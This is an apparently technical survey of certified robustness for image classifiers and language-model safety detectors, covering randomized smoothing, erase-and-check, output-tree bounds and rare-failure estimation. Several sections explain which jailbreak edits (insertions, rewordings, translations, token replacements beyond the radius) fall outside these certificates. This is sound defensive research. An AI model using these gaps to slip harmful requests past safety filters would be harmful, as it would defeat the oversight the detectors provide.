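Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form for images. It adds Gaussian noise to every colour value, meaning an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Certifying one picture takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
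2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability of label A. The probability of any other label is then at most p_B = 1 − p_A.
4. If p_A is above one half, return label A and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the probit function, here giving a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two probit values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No change with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below 1.16 can alter the winning label.

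The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the altered picture. The clouds overlap, so a classifier that nearly always answers A in the first must often answer A in the second. In the worst case, the border between A and the other labels is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length r then lowers the probability of A to

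Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

In the example, the worst-case probability of the top class falls from 99 per cent to 91 per cent at r = 0.5, 63 per cent at r = 1 and 50 per cent at r = 1.16. No classifier with the same p_A can have a lower probability at these distances. Some classifier does reach these values, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

A change of length 1 can alter a single colour value by 255 steps or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture by 8 steps has a length of about 12. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers the usual L∞ attack, which can change every value, only up to about three quarters of a step per value.

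### Model calls, confidence and accuracy

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds for a network of any size or design. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bounds depend only on the noise, the measured probability and the size of the change.

Most of the computation goes into running the model so many times. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without computing a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12 per cent of pictures. An attacker can also make it abstain more often, because a change just inside the radius may leave label A with barely more than half the votes, a lead too narrow for a small sample to confirm.

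The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because 100,000 copies are only a sample. Cohen and colleagues capped this chance at 0.1 per cent for each picture. *LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic bounds, argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses and that lowering it requires many more model runs.

The second objection seems overstated. If all n copies get label A and the permitted chance of error is α, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 1.91 when α is one in a thousand and 1.82 when α is one in a million. Using fewer copies shrinks the radius more. With 1,000 copies and α at one in a thousand, it is at most 1.23.

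More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because it makes pictures harder to classify. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a later alternative, which removes the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because smoothing can treat the denoiser and classifier together as a single black box.

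*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier that follows it has 305 million, and neither needed further training. The table compares the paper's ImageNet results with those of Cohen and colleagues, in per cent. Clean accuracy differs between rows because larger radii generally require more noise.

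| Certified radius | 2019, certified accuracy | 2019, clean accuracy | 2022, certified accuracy | 2022, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 71.1 | 82.8 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 54.3 | 77.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 29.5 | 60.0 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 13.1 | 60.0 |

The denoiser helps greatly at small radii but hardly at all at a radius of 3.0. The classifier scores 88.6 per cent without noise, so the noise lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points in the first row and nearly 29 in the last.

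Diffusion denoisers are still the usual starting point. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls their results state of the art and builds on them, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the 2022 method as a baseline. The second study certified only 250 ImageNet images. With a sample that size, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small improvements may be due to chance.

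*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains and certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 81.0 per cent at a radius where the best earlier method in its comparison had 29.2 per cent, with the radius measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. But it estimates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network instead of counting the labels the network gives to noisy inputs. Unless the proof also limits the error of that approximation, the two figures aren't equally strong guarantees.

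### CLIP and models that write text

Smoothing works on CLIP as it does on any classifier, but the radii can be hard to compare. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), CLIP was about as accurate as a ResNet-101 network on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but less robust. The study measured CLIP's radii after enlarging the pictures from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels. If enlarging repeats each pixel 49 times, the Euclidean length of any change to the small picture grows sevenfold, so CLIP's radius on the original picture is about a seventh of the reported one and its disadvantage is even greater.

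Randomized smoothing counts votes among labels, so a multimodal model's written answers must first be converted into labels. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a classifier for this and prove a certified radius that holds if the classifier's error rate has a known upper limit. They also calculate that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss, which would make the method far more practical for large models. However, the certificate covers only the most common label, so a single answer may still be bad.

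### Masked and replaced tokens

For text, the noise masks random tokens or replaces them with others, and the distance is the number of tokens changed. Chen and colleagues apply this to safety detectors. They prompt a language model to label many noisy copies of a request as safe or unsafe. Before each run, a second model tries to restore the original text, much as a denoiser does for images. The smoothed detector flags the request if the share of copies labelled unsafe reaches a threshold τ.

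The worst case is the solution to a knapsack problem, which here means choosing items with a fixed total weight and the lowest possible total value. Each item is a noisy version of the request. Its weight is its probability when noise is added to the original request, and its value is its probability when noise is added to the attacker's version. Choosing an item means assuming that the detector flags it. The total weight must equal p_A, the share of the original's noisy copies that the detector flags, which is all that is known about the detector. The lowest possible total value is the smallest share of noisy copies of the attacker's version that the detector could flag.

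Suppose a request consists of two words, A and B, the attacker replaces B with C, and the noise masks each word with probability one half. The table gives the probability of each noisy version in per cent, with a dash for a masked word.

| Noisy version | From the original, A B | From the attacker's version, A C |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 25 | 0 |
| – B | 25 | 0 |
| A – | 25 | 25 |
| – – | 25 | 25 |
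| A C | 0 | 25 |
| – C | 0 | 25 |

If the detector flags 90 per cent of the original's copies, the worst case is that these include every copy in the first two rows, which never occur after the attack. Those rows account for 50 of the 90 percentage points. The other 40 must come from the third and fourth rows, which are as likely after the attack as before it, so the detector still flags at least 40 per cent of copies after the attack.

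In general, if the noise masks each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, the guaranteed share is

p_A − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. The term β^d is the probability that the noise masks every changed token, which is the only case in which the two requests look the same. It shrinks quickly. With β = 0.25 and a detector that flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed share is 25 per cent after one change, 6 per cent after two and 1.6 per cent after three.

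Replacing tokens at random gives nearly the same certificate when the vocabulary is large. For images, the Gaussian noise distributions around two similar inputs overlap far more, so classifiers can use a simple majority as the threshold.

### Certified radii for harmful requests

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 50 harmful requests. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere and the noise replaced each token with probability 0.1, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.02 for one built on Vicuna-7B.

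In a second test, they added padding to the end of each request and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. With a replacement probability of 0.25, the average radius for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41 tokens. This radius counts replacements within the noisy region, so it does not guarantee that the detector withstands every six-token addition.

The larger radius comes partly from the assumption that the attacker doesn't change the first ten tokens, which in a short request may contain most of the harmful content. Raising the replacement probability to 0.5 increases the radius to 11.47. At a probability of 1, the detector gets no information from the text after the tenth token, and its radius is infinite. A large radius can therefore mean that the detector isn't using relevant text.

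The results also depend on a very low threshold, τ = 0.000046, at which about one unsafe verdict in 22,000 noisy copies is enough to flag a request. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the average radius over three detectors was below 1, and at 10 per cent it was zero. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts. If none of 100,000 noisy copies of a prompt gets an unsafe verdict, the true rate of unsafe verdicts is below τ with 99 per cent confidence. But they had no separate set of harmless prompts for measuring false alarms.

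Such a low threshold would also require a lot of computation in everyday use, because it would take about 100,000 detector runs to show with the same confidence that a new prompt falls below it. The certificates used a million samples per request, and the full set took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Their 99 per cent confidence applies to each request separately, not to all 50 together.

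A different kind of noise allows a higher threshold. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random subset of k tokens out of N and discards the rest. If the attacker has changed r of the N tokens, the subset contains none of them with probability

C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of N. With 20 tokens, 5 kept and 2 changed, this is 55 per cent. If the detector flagged 99 per cent of the original's subsets, it would still flag at least 54 per cent after the attack, enough for a majority. But it would have to recognise a harmful request from a quarter of its tokens.

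Some certificates rely on assumptions about the attack. The original guarantee for SmoothLLM, the defence that changes random characters, assumed that every attack fails once at least k characters change. In tests with two known kinds of attack, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that success rates fall gradually, so its guarantee allows a small remaining chance of success. This is more realistic, but a new attack may not behave the same way. Chen and colleagues' certificates need no such assumption. For SmoothLLM with a GPT-4o detector, their average radius is 3.84 characters, less than one typical word.

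### What users can change

A radius of two tokens is close to the maximum for this distance measure, because changing three or four tokens can make a typical request in this set harmless. When GPT-4o restored the masked words, the Llama-3-8B detector's radius rose to 2.76, above the average limit of 2.12 implied by the researchers' annotation. The detector may therefore have been certified to keep flagging some requests that were no longer harmful.

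Real users can make far larger changes than the certificates cover, such as rewriting a whole request, translating it or surrounding it with pages of other text. The certificates do not cover insertions or deletions, and inserting one word at the start shifts every later token, which counts as a change at almost every position. Even the white-box tests of the same defences let the attacker add 20 tokens. A completely reworded request is best treated as a new input, and relying on the detector is safe only if it also recognises that version.

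### Erase-and-check

For attacks that only add text, a much simpler argument gives stronger guarantees. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) remove up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the system flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter always flags the original request, the system always flags the attacked version too.

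The filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests is therefore also the system's certified accuracy, whatever the attack. It was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. They tested DistilBERT on 120 requests from the same collection as its training examples, so it could still miss up to about 2.5 per cent of similar requests and a larger share of those worded differently.

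Checking many versions increases the risk of false alarms, since one mistake by the filter is enough to flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system still passed 97 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98 per cent with DistilBERT. But ChatGPT wrote these prompts, so they may be easier to classify than what real users send.

If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system has to try erasing every possible combination of tokens. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with at most six tokens removed. DistilBERT took an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two inserted tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Checking only a random 30 per cent of the shortened versions still caught more than 90 per cent of attacks that added text at the end, but this faster method provides no certificate.

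The proof for erase-and-check is simple because the method protects against only one kind of error, labelling a harmful prompt as safe. The certificate doesn't cover replaced words. It also assumes that added text never makes a harmful request harmless. If added text does make the request harmless, the system still flags the prompt, and that verdict counts as correct under the certificate.

### Certifying a verdict or an answer

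Chen et al. and Kumar et al. both certify a detector's yes-or-no verdict on a prompt. Chen et al. also describe how to certify a model's answers. A judge labels the answer to each noisy prompt as safe or unsafe, and the same calculation then gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe answer.

But this bound is too weak to be useful for answers. Suppose each token is masked with probability 0.25, and a model answers safely on every noisy copy of the original prompt. If two tokens of the prompt are then changed, the certificate guarantees only that at least about 6 per cent of answers will be safe. A detector can use such a low guarantee by setting its threshold below 6 per cent and accepting more false alarms. Lowering the threshold for answers would mean tolerating unsafe ones up to 94 per cent of the time.

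## Checking outputs, safety classifiers and failure rates

Proofs that cover every input near a given one work only on small networks, and smoothing certificates for language models cover changes to only a few tokens. Researchers can give guarantees for larger models if those guarantees cover less, such as only the answers to one prompt.

### Exploring the answers to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so its chance of breaking a rule is the total probability of the answers that break it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on this total by exploring the possible answers as a tree, one token at a time.

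Suppose someone asks a company's assistant, "Who handles complaints?" The rule forbids surnames, and answers have at most two tokens. Running the model on the prompt gives first-token probabilities of 0.6 for "Anna", 0.3 for "Our" and 0.1 for all other tokens combined. Running it again with "Anna" added to the prompt, and once more with "Our" added instead, gives the second-token probabilities that follow each word.

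| First token | Second token | Probability of the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (0.6) | end of answer (0.7) | 0.42 | follows the rule |
| Anna (0.6) | Smith (0.2) | 0.12 | breaks the rule |
| Anna (0.6) | any other (0.1) | 0.06 | unknown |
| Our (0.3) | team (0.9) | 0.27 | follows the rule |
| Our (0.3) | any other (0.1) | 0.03 | unknown |
| any other (0.1) | not explored | 0.10 | unknown |

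The answer that breaks the rule has a probability of 12 per cent, and the unknown ones add up to 19 per cent. The chance of giving a surname is therefore between 12 and 31 per cent. In general,

V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S,

where V is the total probability of the answers known to break the rule and S is that of the answers known to follow it. These limits hold whenever the program stops, and further exploration can only narrow them. They also have no chance of error, apart from mistakes by the program that checks answers against the rule.

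BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this settles every sequence more probable than a chosen limit in the fewest possible model runs. But many less probable sequences can remain, and together they may account for much of the total probability.

### How tight the limits are

The study first appeared in December 2025, and its revised version covers five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three rules forbid email addresses from a public collection of company emails, insecure code, and text that a toxicity classifier scores at 0.5 or higher. Wadhwa and colleagues used 300 prompts per rule and placed each request in a context designed to make the model break the rule, so the results don't describe ordinary use. They limited answers to 16 tokens in the email test and 32 in the other two.

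The table shows the average limits, in per cent, on the probability of a toxic answer. For comparison, the researchers drew whole answers at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct answers they saw. The last column gives the number of prompts for which BEAVER proved that the probability of a toxic answer is above 10 per cent.

| Model | BEAVER | Random answers | Prompts proved risky, of 300 |
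|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2–31.6 | 0.3–34.6 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.4–43.4 | 0.4–44.8 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6–99.6 | 2.3–99.8 | 262 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3–96.9 | 4.6–98.0 | 281 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3–97.8 | 2.8–98.9 | 279 |

BEAVER's limits are much tighter and take less computation. For Gemma, it needed an average of 595 model runs per prompt, compared with 2,166 for the random answers. Each prompt took about two minutes.

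The comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is, because adding up the probabilities of individual answers is a poor way to use a random sample. The limit of 2,500 model runs allows about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 55 of them were toxic, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would run from about 59 to 80 per cent, narrower than BEAVER's limits for Gemma. Unlike a confidence interval, however, BEAVER's limits are certain to contain the true rate.

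Even with answers this short, BEAVER left between 21 and 39 per cent of the probability unsettled on average. It can therefore prove that a model often breaks a rule, but it is far from proving that a model does so less than once in a thousand answers. Longer answers make this harder because each one accounts for very little of the total probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 3 per cent at 32 tokens and about 2 in 100 trillion at 300 tokens.

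Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a similar tree and pass it to a model checker, a program that verifies systems whose state changes at random. A user can ask, for example, how likely a biased phrase is to appear within the next ten tokens. At each step, the tool keeps the most likely tokens until they reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 90 per cent, or a maximum number, such as three. It sends all other tokens to a single end state.

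The result is exact for this reduced tree, but the end state can hold most of the probability. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the probability, the tree covers only 35 per cent after ten tokens and 3 per cent after 32. Finding no biased text in the reduced tree is therefore weak evidence about the full model.

### Why one prompt does not cover another

Changing the prompt can change every probability in the tree, so limits for one prompt don't apply to another, even if both ask for the same thing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability was 0.02 per cent with the original wording and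 45 per cent with the worst rewording.

The model's own reasoning can matter in the same way. Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to the answers that could follow chains of reasoning from two models. In cases where the code drafted in the reasoning obeyed the security rule, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of breaking it 22 per cent of the time for one model and 49 per cent for the other. These figures come from only ten prompts.

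Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set, so the number they proved risky gives a lower limit on the share of risky prompts in the whole set. For toxicity prompts, the lower limits at 95 per cent confidence are 83 to 90 per cent for Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama, and 14 and 26 per cent for the two Qwen3 models. These limits do not apply to prompts that people write in some other way.

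### Certifying the last step of a safety classifier

Proving something about part of a safety classifier is much easier than proving it about the whole classifier. In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues limited their proof to the last step, which turns an internal vector h into a score w·h + c and labels the text harmful if the score is above a threshold t. They drew boxes around the vectors of known toxic texts and found that every arrangement of boxes contained points the classifier would label harmless.

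That result adds little to an ordinary test. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes had already scored as low as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the threshold, and any box that contains the vector of such a text must fail.

A classifier that passed could still wrongly label harmless texts as harmful. The single box for a classifier built on GPT-2 contained at least 44 per cent of the harmless test texts, and the classifier would have to label all of those texts harmful to pass.

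Kezins and colleagues also tried a softer description of the region, fitting one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the vectors. If a distribution has mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the entries of the vectors vary together, the score follows a bell curve too. The share of it above the threshold is

1 − Φ((t − w·μ − c) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The table sets this certified share beside the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts, all in per cent. The low threshold is the highest one at which the classifier catches all 100 harmful texts.

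| Classifier | Certified share, usual threshold | Harmful texts caught, usual threshold | Certified share, low threshold | Harmless texts flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55 | 86 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90 | 85 | 98 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 100 | 80 | 3 |

The certified share is below the share of harmful texts that the classifier caught, by 31 points for BERT and 20 points for Llama. These gaps are too large for chance to explain in a sample of 100 texts, so the bell curves probably describe the vectors poorly. The formula is exact for the fitted curve, but its accuracy on real texts depends on how well the curve fits the vectors. BERT gets a perfect score at the low threshold, but its classifier also flags most harmless texts at that threshold.

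Like the boxes, the bell curves have no proven link to actual sentences. Closing this gap would require a proof that every harmful sentence in some stated set lands inside the region. That proof would need limits on the whole network before the last step, and full-network proofs can't yet provide them for models of this size. Kezins and colleagues call this an open problem.

### What 10,000 clean samples prove

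Testers can also give up proof and estimate how often a model fails. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

When 10,000 samples contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. But a rate of 0.03 per cent still means about 3,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean samples.

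Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025. Its upper limit for the same 10,000 samples is 0.037 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use. If a tester takes 100 answers to each of 100 random prompts and finds no failures, the model could still fail often on up to 3 per cent of prompts, because the 10,000 answers cover only 100 prompts. The limit also covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit on the real rate doubles.

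False alarms have the opposite effect. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, a judge model labelled 1.6 per cent of its answers harmful. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests had at least one answer labelled harmful. With that many answers, even a very low rate of false alarms could produce much of this figure, as it could for attacks that make many attempts. The figure for OLMo-3-7B was only 17.9 per cent, so the judge can't have raised many false alarms on that model's answers.

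### Estimating rarer failures

Ordinary sampling needs about 1/p runs to see a single failure, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They take answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for the difference:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the answer. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model writes it once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model will write it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. 500 samples from the original model would most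 likely contain no harmful answer.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to write every harmful answer that the original can. If the altered model hardly ever writes one kind of harmful answer, most estimates will miss that kind and be too low.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates generally match those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, they left out requests that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 samples, so the comparison can't show whether very small estimates, such as their figure of about 5 in a trillion, are right. The benchmark is also imprecise at low rates, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800.

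Other methods split a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose an answer must pass through three stages to fail, and has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching each stage after the one before it. The failure then has a 1 in a million chance, but researchers can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand runs. These methods need a score for how close an unfinished answer is to failing. The ideal score is the probability that the answer will fail, but at the start of an answer, that is the probability researchers are trying to find.

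Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate failure rates by sampling only from the original model, without training a second one. They regularly shift computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling.

Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come without a guarantee of accuracy. They explore the tree of answers as BEAVER does, but start with branches that look likely to become harmful. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a proven lower limit on the model's failure rate. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, a search of 1,000 tokens gave a lower limit of about 4 in ten million, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens gave an upper limit of 5.2 per cent. The model can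 therefore fail on this prompt, but its failure rate could be anywhere between those limits.

### Estimates under random changes

The methods above keep the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that draw inputs at random and estimate how often those inputs lead to a particular output.

RoMA, which Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, adapt from image classifiers, also varies the input, but only around a given sentence. It estimates the share of random changes that leave a classifier's label the same:

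1. Make up to 1,000 altered versions of the sentence, for example by replacing words with similar ones.
2. Run the classifier on each version and record its confidence in the second most likely label.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a bell curve, and if not, try to transform them so that they do.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often the second label would win.

Fitting a curve lets RoMA estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, provided that the curve is right. On six small networks whose failures could be counted exactly, RoMA's estimates were off by 0.06 to 1.00 percentage points. But these networks had true failure rates of 10.6 to 95 per cent, so an error of one point mattered little. The same error would be more than 30 times as large as a failure rate of 0.03 per cent.

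The bell curve fitted 82 and 75 per cent of sentences for two versions of BERT that classify film reviews. When words were replaced, the models' average robustness scores were 97.2 and 96.6 per cent. The curve did not fit for typos, even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues then tested every single-letter replacement and found a score of 94.61 per cent for the better version, close to the 94.44 per cent from a sample of 500 sentences. A plain average was therefore accurate without the curve. All these scores describe random changes, but an attacker needs only one of the 5 per cent of typos that change the label.

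A system in use could in principle compute such an estimate for each new input. For replaced words, the estimates for all 1,821 sentences took under 36 minutes, or a little over a second each. For typos, they took about 20 seconds per sentence. But BERT has only 110 million parameters, and a thousand extra runs per input would take far more computation with a large language model.

### When the figure no longer applies

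A failure rate is an average over the prompts that people send. If a share aᵢ of prompts is of kind i and the model fails on that kind at rate pᵢ, the overall rate is

a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …

Suppose a model fails on one in a million ordinary prompts but on 10 per cent of a rare kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts. It will fail about 110 times in ten million prompts. If new users raise the share of the rare kind to 1 per cent, it will fail about 10,000 times in the same number of prompts, although the model hasn't changed. A test of 10,000 prompts from before the new users arrived would have contained about one of the rare kind and would probably have found no failures.

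Angell and colleagues try to forecast the worst case among future prompts. If F is the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance of meeting at least one among 1,000 new prompts is 63 per cent. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the 7,725 prompts were rewordings of only 309 requests, split at random. Nearly every "new" prompt was therefore another wording of a request already in the sample. The formula also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

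Attackers break this assumption by searching for the prompts on which the model fails most often. They can also repeat a prompt until a rare failure occurs.

A measured failure rate also stops being reliable when the developer retrains the model or changes the instructions placed before each prompt, since either can change the probabilities of all the model's answers. Testers then need a new sample, even if users keep sending the same prompts.
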